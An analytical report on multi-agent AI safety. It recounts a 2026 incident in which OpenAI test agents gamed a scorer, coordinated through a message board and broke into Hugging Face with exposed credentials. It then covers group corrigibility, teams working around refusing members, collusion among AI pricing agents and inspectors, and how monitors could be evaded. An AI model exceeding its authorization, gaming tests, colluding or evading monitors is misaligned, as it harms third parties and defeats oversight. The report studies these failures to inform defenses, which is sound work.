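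Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. They made mistakes, so many of the investigation's figures are estimates.

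### How the agents organised themselves

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret text. Some of the tasks seem impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

Late on 8 July, one agent decided that its task could not be done and left a request for help in an internal service that supplied software to all the agents. Others replied there, and it became a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

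The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget contacted it, and PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The second agent, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI withheld part of the name), became the main coordinator. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to a fifth on 9 July and a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents often passed parts of their work on to others, so PHASEONE[big] also influenced agents it hadn't messaged. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

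The agents also made rules. A HOLD was a request to pause, a VETO blocked a proposal, and an "owner" had sole charge of a shared file or tool. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate with a spare copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. But another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. One agent also complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

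After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them had signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July. The agents used these signatures, a small version of the identifiers proposed for agent markets, to decide whose orders to trust.

Some agents even gave up their own chances of passing the test. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that believed they had already failed, and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent hesitated until another told it that the result "saves hundreds". Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. These sacrifices were often small, though, because many of the volunteers had little left to lose.

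### From cheating to an attack

Within hours of the board's opening, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret texts without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the texts. In most of their later work, they tried to fool this imagined check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and began assigning other agents to different parts of the attack.

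At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the attack's 11 most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but do not know which. By then the attack had produced nothing that helped with the scorer. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Many agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

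### Which unit could have stopped it?

Stopping any single *instance* would have achieved little, because others were doing much the same things. A different group of agents had set up a smaller message board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 set up the main one. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within hours of each other.

Watching every instance looks more promising. The agents wrote out their plans in plain language, and OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That system was not running on these tests. OpenAI had also improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so they may do less well against something new. Monitoring also helps only if staff act on the alerts. On 27 June, a security tool flagged an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff investigated and linked the activity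 to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The *model* would have been a better target for control. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Without this model, an attack on this scale would have been unlikely. OpenAI's records showed that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to the model, but OpenAI discovered this only afterwards.

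Agents running on several models caused problems. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents on a third model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 have also coordinated across test runs that should have been separate, according to Anderson, who cites the UK's AI Security Institute. A model's behavior can also change greatly with its instructions. With the standard ChatGPT instructions and tools, OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test.

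Anyone reading the board could easily find the coordinators, because they put their names on their assignments. But JAN183411, not PHASEONE[big], was a main coordinator of the attack, and it took on that role hours after agents had begun extracting data. Most agents did not need orders to join. Of 100 that joined around the busiest hour, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. If OpenAI had stopped PHASEONE[big] on 9 July, another agent with a large budget could have taken over its notes, just as PHASEONE[big] had taken over its predecessor's.

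Stopping all the coordinators at once may have worked, and the drop in activity on 12 July fits this. But many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack was already failing to produce anything useful, so it is unclear how much losing the coordinators mattered.

OpenAI had already cleared the shared channel once by accident. Agents had been leaving messages in the software service since May, and in early July they used it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the service to fix a security problem, which deleted the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were exchanging messages there again. They still had impossible tasks and a place where each could see what the others had left.

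Cutting off the agents' access to the service, as OpenAI did after 20 July, would very probably have prevented the attack. This doesn't prove that the attack depended on communication, because the service was also the agents' route to the internet. Closing a channel can also make the group harder to monitor, because the agents may move to several less visible ones. OpenAI estimates that one part of the service carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the service, so monitoring that part could have caught nearly all of them.

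Only the operator could have taken all of these steps. OpenAI also had the earliest warning, because in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, faults the company for not passing that information up to its leaders. OpenAI accepts that the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. If they had, they would have had a strong reason to delay the new tests that led to the attack.

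But the operator saw only its own side of the incident. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. OpenAI learned of its agents' breach about a week late, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After that, nobody doubted which company was responsible, the question that schemes such as the A-corp try to answer.

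### Did the group make its members worse?

Anderson gives two possible explanations for the incident. The group may have made its members worse, because bad ideas spread from agent to agent. Or most of the agents on the board may have already been trying to cheat when they found it, since an agent was unlikely to find the board without looking for a way around its task.

There is good evidence that the board attracted agents that were already inclined to cheat. Nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the board's 1,200 members were only 6% of them, so it could have filled with cheats without changing any agent's behavior. Agents had also broken rules before much of a group had formed. In May, one tried to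 get a missing file with a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential.

The agents' influence on one another is easiest to see in those that had doubts. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took the message as authorisation and carried on. A different agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four behaviour patterns that contributed to the incident.

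The gathering of cheats probably explains most of the board's membership. It explains the attack less well, because an agent willing to cheat on a test is not necessarily willing to break into a company. Yet the jump from 20% to over 90% does not prove that the agents' inclinations changed, because they had just received a working method and some may have been willing all along but unable.

A group can also become worse than its average member even if no member changes its views. Some agents read the board, wrote that the attack was unethical, and left. Their departure removed the agents most likely to object, and the willing ones carried on together.

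### Agents that wait alone but not together

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent in it is corrigible.

The analysis starts from an older model of one agent, which can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits and the human blocks the action whenever it would be harmful, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait for approval.

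The reason is weaker when the human makes mistakes. Let the agent's estimate of the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the human's decisions are. The agent then waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the agent waits if β is 1, because the limit is 2. If β is 3, the limit is about 0.67, so it acts without asking.

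Suppose two countries each have an AI system that detects a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for its government, or switch itself off. Each pair of payoffs lists the first country's payoff first.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

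If the second system is off, the first does better by waiting (5 against 4), so it would pass a test on its own. Waiting is also better if the second system waits. But if the second acts, the first gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore stable outcomes, and two systems that each expect the other to act will both act, getting 3 each instead of 6.

If the first system assigns probability p to the second waiting, its expected payoff is 2 + 4p from waiting and 3 + p from acting, so it should wait when p is at least one third. Two systems therefore need little trust in each other to wait, but agents in a larger group need much more if a single agent that acts early spoils the outcome for everyone who waits. With the same payoffs and eleven other agents, each independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all eleven wait is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. That is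 below one third, so the twelfth should act.

Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if every agent prefers waiting in every stable outcome. The cable example therefore shows that a group can fail this strict standard, but not how often groups will. The example also involves rivals, whereas the agents on the message board mostly wanted to help one another. The danger is greatest between operators that distrust each other, and neither can remove it by improving its own agent. The two governments could do more by agreeing on how long both systems must wait and letting each other check that they do.

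### Teams that behave worse than one agent

A group can do worse than its members even without rivalry. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten of the jobs were consulting projects based on real US enforcement actions. One, for example, was to raise a bank's profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The other two jobs were software projects in which the business goal conflicted with people's safety or with accurate news.

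With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some of that gap came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also scored single agents higher on ethics.

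One cause is that teams work around a member that refuses. When one agent refused, the others stopped emailing it and kept working with those who were willing. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of refusing a bad project. A single agent then turns it down 60% of the time. A team of five that works around refusals gives up only if all five refuse, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if they decide independently. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so the true figure would lie between 8% and 60%. Similarly, the objectors on the message board left and the rest continued.

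The other cause is the division of work. In one of the software projects, a program decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment costs eight times as much as a discharge, and a quarter of the patients have sepsis, so treating exactly the right patients costs 2.75 times as much as discharging everyone (0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75). Suppose a manager tells one agent to detect sepsis and another to lower the average cost. The second agent can do its job well by making the program discharge patients who have sepsis. A single agent that writes the whole program has both aims.

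Criminals can divide work this way on purpose. Anderson recounts a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. A monitor that reads one agent's work at a time may find nothing wrong with any piece.

Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers alone did not close the gap. They tested five models and claim only that teams can behave worse, not that every team does. They also chose jobs in which profit and ethics conflict, so the gap should be smaller in everyday work. But their comparison has an advantage over the July incident because the researchers decided which agents worked in teams, so the gap can't be explained by the worst agents joining teams.

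Making each agent reliable doesn't necessarily make the group reliable either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents sorting cases by urgency, in which joint errors were 3.5 times as common as they would have been if the agents had erred independently. The agents agreed in 57% of the errors, so an operator that checked only the cases where they disagreed would have missed those errors.

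### Matching the unit to the harm

No single unit suits every kind of harm.

| Harm | Unit to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One agent misuses an account or a tool | Instance | Stopping it is quick and leaves the others working |
| Many agents have the same fault from training | Model | Every copy has the fault, so stopping a few achieves little |
| Agents that should be separate pool their discoveries | Shared channel | Without it each agent has only its own findings, but clearing it is not enough |
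| A few agents direct a harmful project | All the coordinators at once | If only one stops, another can take over its role |
| Someone splits a harmful job into innocent-looking parts | Operator | It can compare the parts with the purpose of the whole job |
| Rival operators' agents push one another into acting early | Agreement between operators, or the environment they share | Neither operator can make waiting safe alone |

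The first four are within an operator's reach if it runs all the agents, so a rule addressed to the operator covers them as long as the operator knows what is happening. In July, OpenAI could have acted but didn't understand what was happening. A useful rule would therefore require someone at the company to look at the group as a whole and have the authority to stop it. If a customer hires agents from several firms, there may be no operator that can see the whole job, and the marketplace or the customer would have to do the comparing.

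### How to tell the two readings apart

OpenAI already holds some of the evidence. The July tests ran for about 19 hours before the first new message board appeared, so agents in that period had no group to join. Researchers could compare them with agents that worked for the same length of time on the same impossible tasks after the board opened. If the early agents also tried to break into outside companies, the group probably mattered less than it seems. The comparison would be imperfect because the model had already come across message boards during training.

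An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. Researchers would copy the test into a sealed network containing a fake company and randomly assign agents to three conditions. Some would work alone, some would receive a working attack method as a plain technical note, and the rest would receive the same method in messages from agents that were already attacking. A fourth group, not randomly assigned, would consist of agents that had found a message board on their own.

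Suppose 5% of the agents attack when alone, 15% with the technical note, 50% with the messages, and 70% of those that found the board. Knowing how to attack would then account for 10 percentage points and the other agents' influence for 35. The last 20 would arise because agents that look for a board are more likely to attack anyway. Without the technical note, the first two effects would be indistinguishable, as they are in the July records.

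What developers should do first depends on which effect is larger. If it is influence, agents need training to distrust instructions from other agents, and operators should guard the channels between them even when every agent has passed its own tests. If the board mainly brings together agents that would cheat anyway, it would help more to remove impossible tasks, reward agents for stopping when they are stuck, and withdraw models that keep looking for ways around the rules. OpenAI has begun training its models both to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken. Doing both is sensible while nobody knows which effect is larger, but any improvement in its next models will not show which explanation was right.

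## Do outside rules change how groups of agents behave?

OpenAI can retrain its own agents, but a regulator or marketplace usually can't retrain the agents it oversees and has to rely on rules. Supporters of institutions for AI agents expect agents to break a written instruction when they gain from doing so, but to follow a rule backed by a penalty. Researchers have tested this mostly on cartels, which AI sellers often form when nobody stops them.

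### What a penalty has to outweigh

In *Cournot competition*, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If its rival makes r units, a firm that makes q units earns

(100 − q − r − 10) × q = (90 − r − q) × q

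which is highest at q = (90 − r) / 2. When both firms follow this formula, each makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 30 × 30 = 900 per round.

A cartel would produce the monopoly output of 45 units, or 22.5 per firm. The price would rise to 55, and each firm would make a profit of 45 per unit, for a total of 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.5 per round. That is 112.5 more than each would earn without the cartel.

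An expected penalty above 112.5 per round removes this gain. If the authority catches the cartel in one round out of four, the fine has to be above 450 (112.5 / 0.25). A fine of 75% of the firm's profit would be enough, but a fine of 35% would be too small, because it comes to about 354, or 89 per round on average.

### A governance graph

Two papers from January 2026 propose a way to attach such penalties to AI agents. The first, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026), starts from a distinction that Ostrom drew with Sue Crawford, a fellow political scientist. A norm states who must do what, and when, while a rule adds an "or else", a penalty for not complying. A prompt that forbids collusion is only a norm, so an agent will follow it if its training or goals happen to favor doing so.

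Pierucci and colleagues use a *governance graph* to attach penalties to rules. The graph consists of states, such as "active" and "suspended", and the permitted moves between them. A public file, the manifest, lists the evidence that triggers each move and the resulting penalty. One program, the Oracle, checks public records such as quantities and market shares for that evidence. Another, the Controller, makes only the moves that the manifest permits and records them in a permanent log.

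The smallest useful graph has two states, active and suspended, but it gives a minor anomaly the same penalty as a blatant cartel. The tested version has five states, and a firm might move through them as follows.

1. The firm starts as *active*. By round 5 it makes almost nothing but product A, while its rival makes almost nothing but product B.
2. The Oracle detects this, and the Controller moves the firm to *warning*. Its agent finds a notice in its next prompt that the firm is under review until round 11 and should diversify. The warning itself costs nothing.
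3. The firm carries on, so the Controller moves it to *fined* and takes 35% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. On a profit of $1,000, the fine is $350. Further violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%.
4. The firm starts making more of product B. After two clean rounds it earns a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while one firm still has more than about 77% of a product's sales.
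5. It moves to *credited* for a short time and then back to active.

If the firm had kept coordinating with its rival, the Controller could have *suspended* it, for example by forcing its output to zero for five rounds.

Pierucci and colleagues think a graph has a large advantage in big populations because it needs to be checked only once, however many agents it governs, whereas checking how each pair in a group of a thousand agents behaves together would take 499,500 checks. This seems too optimistic, because someone has to check that the penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains depend on who is in the market. If a third firm joins the Cournot example, each firm earns 506.25 by competing and 675 in a cartel, so each firm's gain from colluding rises from 112.5 to 168.75. A fine of 500 with a one-in-four chance of detection costs a firm 125 per round on average,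 which is enough to deter two firms but not three.

### The experiment

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the graph in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. They used a Cournot market with two firms and two products. A separate AI agent ran each firm, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. Each agent could see the last 30 rounds and keep notes, but could not send messages to its rival.

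The researchers were looking for *market division*, in which each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. Lin and colleagues had found this in 2024 among AI agents in a similar market, where each firm could make a different product more cheaply than its rival.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 games under each of three conditions, making 90 games per condition. The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and artificially low output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nothing happened to firms that ignored the prohibition. In the third, the Oracle and Controller enforced the graph.

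The researchers graded each game from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing it with textbook competition. For instance, a game counted as severe if a firm's specialisation was more than 150% above the competitive level.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
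| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average grade in all six pairs. If the graph had no effect, the chance of all six grades moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. The prohibition lowered the grade in four pairs and raised it in two. The largest rise was for the two copies of GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60.

In this market, a package of monitoring, notices and fines worked far better than a written ban. It is less clear which part of the package was responsible. Agents under the graph received a new notice every round advising them to diversify, and they may just have followed that advice. The experiment did not test the notices without the fines. The researchers had also adjusted the graph in pilot games before settling on the version used in the final ones, while the prohibition was a single fixed text.

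The Oracle and the researchers' grades relied on the same measures, concentration and specialisation, so an agent that learned to satisfy the Oracle also improved its grade. Those measures don't always track harm to customers. In Lin and colleagues' market, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That puts about 85 units of each product on sale at about $58, compared with about 73 units at $63 under textbook competition. Such a game would count as severe collusion even though customers paid less. Lower profits under the graph don't prove that customers gained either, since the fines themselves reduced profits.

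The graph also intervened often. In 90 games it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and only nine games had no interventions. Most firms set off the detector before they changed course, whereas a perfect deterrent would rarely need to punish anyone.

### Fines without notices, and instructions that work

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closer to testing penalties alone. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57 without rules and 0.24 when the prompt warned that the authorities were monitoring the market. In a third condition, a hidden regulator deducted expected damages from their profits when prices stayed high, and the average fell to 0.08. The agents saw only that they had earned less. Garra ran just seven games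 per condition, but the result suggests that financial penalties can change agents' behaviour without any advice.

But ordinary instructions changed prices even more. The agents behind Garra's figures were advised against doing anything that would undermine profitability. Agents told instead that lower prices usually increase sales averaged −0.17 without any regulator. Agents may therefore respond strongly to instructions about how to do business, even if a ban on collusion has little effect.

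Small fines may not reduce collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a game in which an AI "warden" had instructions to keep prices low with the smallest possible fines. The warden fined two sellers running on a small DeepSeek model about 4% of their profits, and collusion barely fell. A seller earned 33.75 per round in a perfect cartel and 22.30 under competition, so only a fine of about a third of the cartel's profit would have removed the gain.

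The same study found that a stronger model could follow a written ban. When told to avoid collusion, the small model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90, which hurt customers and reduced its own profits. GPT-5.4, given the same instruction, lowered its price from $1.55 to $1.47, almost exactly the competitive level. Bans may therefore have failed in the *Institutional AI* experiment partly because its models were weak. But GPT-5.4 had colluded only mildly without the instruction, so this result doesn't show that a ban would work when collusion is much more profitable.

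### Five human tools against cartels

Human authorities use fines and other tools against collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort these tools into five kinds and look for an equivalent of each for AI agents. All five become less reliable when cartel members can be copied or replaced.

*Sanctions*, like reputations, need to attach to the operator of an AI agent, because the operator can replace the agent. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. A marketplace could also fine AI agents, take away some of their tools, or ban them. But the operator of a banned agent could change 1% of the model and bring it back under a new name. Similarly, a five-round suspension has almost no effect on the operator if a replacement starts in the next round.

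*Leniency for informers* turns the members of a cartel against one another because each fears that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel. An AI marketplace could likewise exempt the first agent to report a cartel from penalties. But copies of one model that always decide alike have no such fear, since either all of them confess or none does, and they earn more by staying silent. An operator could also create a disposable agent to join a cartel and collect the reward for reporting it. Some agents may have nothing to confess, because they learned to keep prices high without any internal concept of collusion.

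*Monitoring* should be easier in one respect, because AI agents leave more complete records than human traders do. But copies of an agent may make the same move at the same moment without coordinating, and simultaneous changes are one of the patterns the Oracle treats as suspicious. Operators could also test thousands of copies against an imitation of the detector and deploy those it missed.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not reveal collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers altered the internal activity of the small DeepSeek model to make it more or less collusive. Its share of the possible cartel gains ranged from 1% to 78%, but an AI judge that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Lee and Park and instead tests whether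 sellers enforce the cartel. OpenAI's monitors would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack because those agents wrote openly about breaking in, whereas a decision to match a competitor's price looks innocent even when written down.

*Market design* makes cartels harder to form. When a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the French mobile phone market in 2012, the other three launched the cheap brands they had been holding back. A new AI seller adds little competition if it is a copy of the existing sellers and makes decisions the same way. Garra instead added a simple program that could not be persuaded to collude to a market with two AI sellers. The program charged random prices around the competitive level, and the AI sellers' prices fell below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market.

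Mixing models may reduce collusion less than adding sellers does. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which mixing models reduced collusion, but in the *Institutional AI* experiment mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. Another option is to hide agents' identities, which would stop them from forming lasting partnerships but would also make it harder to keep records of offenders.

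*Governance* covers the procedures around a market, such as placing independent observers at construction tenders or rotating inspectors so that they don't grow too close to the firms they inspect. Rotating AI inspectors achieves little if each new inspector is a copy of the last. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring AI agents to earn a certificate by pricing competitively in secret tests. Any change to an agent's prompt or training would void its certificate, so an operator that updates its agents weekly would need to have them recertified each week.

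### Who monitors the monitors?

Any authority that has to watch millions of transactions will need AI inspectors, which might also collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work on computer code. An agent could accept its partner's work only after reading the full record of how the partner did it. These records were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages could hold only 200, so agents could follow the rule only by rejecting the work. However, a correct verdict earned 10 points and the work was usually good, so agents could earn more points by accepting it.

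The two agents in a pair never both accepted each other's work without a reward, but many pairs began to do so, on the basis of short summaries, when there was one. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models.

| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
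| Stopped the reward and told the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Deducted 10 points for each improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Deducted 10 points and explained why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of later rounds in which both agents still accepted. The penalty was weak, because it only cancelled the 10 points a correct acceptance earned. An explanation helped much more with GPT-6-Luna than with the other two models.

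Replacing one of the two agents did not reliably stop the collusion either. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. When both agents were new, they began colluding that quickly in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. Newcomers running on a different model were soon colluding in 69 of 90 runs. An authority that dismisses one corrupt inspector may therefore find that the remaining one soon colludes with the replacement.

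The rule these agents were breaking made their job impossible, so accepting a summary was a fairly sensible response at first. When Cahyono allowed them to send complete records, they went back to checking carefully and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. An authority should therefore make sure that its inspectors can follow its rules before it punishes them. Ordinary price cartels have no such easy remedy, because their members collude for profit.

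The Oracle can't collude, because it is a fixed program that compares numbers with thresholds. But firms can learn to stay just inside those thresholds, for instance by never taking more than 77% of a product's sales. An AI inspector might notice this, but people would then have to check the inspector. They can do so without reading every transaction by planting known violations. If an inspector overlooks one violation in five, it will miss at least one of ten planted cases with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This works only if the inspector can't tell planted cases from real ones.

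### Slow rules and unfamiliar harms

Agents can change their strategy within minutes, as Idowu and colleagues point out, while laws can take years. A governance graph can be updated faster than a law because its thresholds and fines are entries in a file. But somebody needs the authority to change them, and firms can't plan around penalties that change every hour. A compromise would be to let the program adjust its thresholds within limits set by people, which fits Törnberg's proposal that people keep control of the highest level of rules.

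A harder problem is that researchers know in advance what harm to look for in a laboratory market. They choose how demand responds to price, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly. Nobody can do this in a real market, where high prices may just reflect high costs. Other kinds of harm have no such benchmark. For example, measuring market concentration would not have helped OpenAI foresee its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for enforced rules is therefore strongest where people can define a violation in advance and measure it, as with prices or fishing quotas.

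### A test of what makes rules bind

Researchers could separate the effects of instructions, notices and fines in the one-product Cournot market, using current models. They would vary three things.

1. *What the agents read.* Their prompts would contain nothing about collusion, a one-sentence ban, or full notices every round.
2. *How large the fines are.* With one round in four caught, the fine would be 0, 240 or 720, which makes the expected penalty 0, 60 or 180 per round. The gain from a cartel is 112.5.
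3. *Whether agents can escape.* In half of the games with fines, an operator could avoid an unpaid fine by replacing its agent.

This makes 15 combinations. Running 90 games for each would take 1,350 games and let the researchers estimate the share of games with a cartel to within about ten percentage points. They would judge success by the price customers pay.

If penalties work by making collusion unprofitable, a fine of 240 should leave most cartels intact and a fine of 720 should break them up, whatever the agents read. If most of the effect comes from the notices, the size of the fine will hardly matter. If a one-sentence ban is enough even without fines, the claim that instructions don't constrain agents no longer holds, at least when collusion pays only this much. If cartels come back when operators can replace their agents, the fines have to apply to the operator rather than to individual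 agents.

The researchers could then repeat the most successful combination, replacing the fixed program with AI inspectors, some of which run on the same model as the firms. Any rise in prices would show how much protection customers lose when AI systems enforce the rules.

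## Can care for human interests survive competition among AI agents?

A fine protects people only as long as someone outside the market can collect it. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Chassang (2026) imagines a future in which nobody can. In this scenario, AI agents do all the productive work, and people have no power over them beyond having written their original principles. Chassang asks whether the agents could still keep one another generous towards people by refusing to trade with selfish agents.

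Hendrycks, Critch, and Ely and Szentes all expect competition to work against people. Chassang's model quantifies how much an agent gives up by caring for people, so it can be used to calculate when competition will eliminate that care.

### The farming game

Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Beer, the only valuable product, needs both. Each round has three steps.

1. *Planting.* Each farm chooses a seed and harvests *y* units of its crop.
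2. *Trading.* Each barley farm meets a randomly chosen hops farm. They read each other's principles, and each accepts or refuses the trade. Let τ be 1 if a farm accepts and 0 if it refuses. Farm *i*, meeting farm *j*, then makes y(i) × τ(i) × τ(j) units of beer, so a single refusal leaves both with nothing.
3. *Dividing.* Each farm gives a share *s* of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and others take over their land, with chances proportional to what they invested. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that acquired it.

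In the mathematical version, a farm chooses *s* to maximise log(1 − s) + a × log(s), where *a* is the weight it puts on humans. The best choice is where a / s = 1 / (1 − s), which gives

s = a / (1 + a).

A farm with a weight of 1 gives away half of its beer, and one with a weight of 0.25 gives away a fifth. A selfish farm, with a weight of 0, keeps everything.

Selection here acts on what farms care about, and only indirectly on what they do. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* calls this the indirect approach to evolutionary game theory. Under this approach, refusing to trade with a selfish farm differs from fining it, because the refusal slows the farm's growth without making it reform. Generous principles survive only if the farms that hold them grow faster.

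### Why generosity alone disappears

Suppose 99 altruistic farms each give away half of their beer and one selfish farm gives away none. Every farm harvests one unit and accepts every trade, so each altruist invests 0.5 and the selfish farm invests 1. If every farm is new in each generation, the number of selfish farms per 99 altruists doubles each time. It reaches 128 after seven generations, which makes selfish farms the majority, and after ten generations they make up 91% of the population.

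Smaller gifts only delay this. If the altruists gave away a tenth, the selfish farms would need 44 generations to become a majority.

Competition between groups doesn't help generosity survive either. Chassang points out that beer given to people doesn't help any farm grow, so even a population consisting only of sharers invests less than a selfish one.

### Refusing to trade with the selfish

*Altruistic enforcement* adds a condition to altruism. In its simplest, first-order form, a farm shares with people and trades only with others that share.

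Suppose, again as an illustration, that a fraction *p* of farms are enforcers that give away half, and the rest are selfish and trade only with one another because nobody else will have them. An enforcer meets an acceptable partner with probability p and invests half of its beer, so it invests 0.5p on average. A selfish farm invests 1 − p. The enforcers grow faster if

0.5p > 1 − p, which means p > 2/3.

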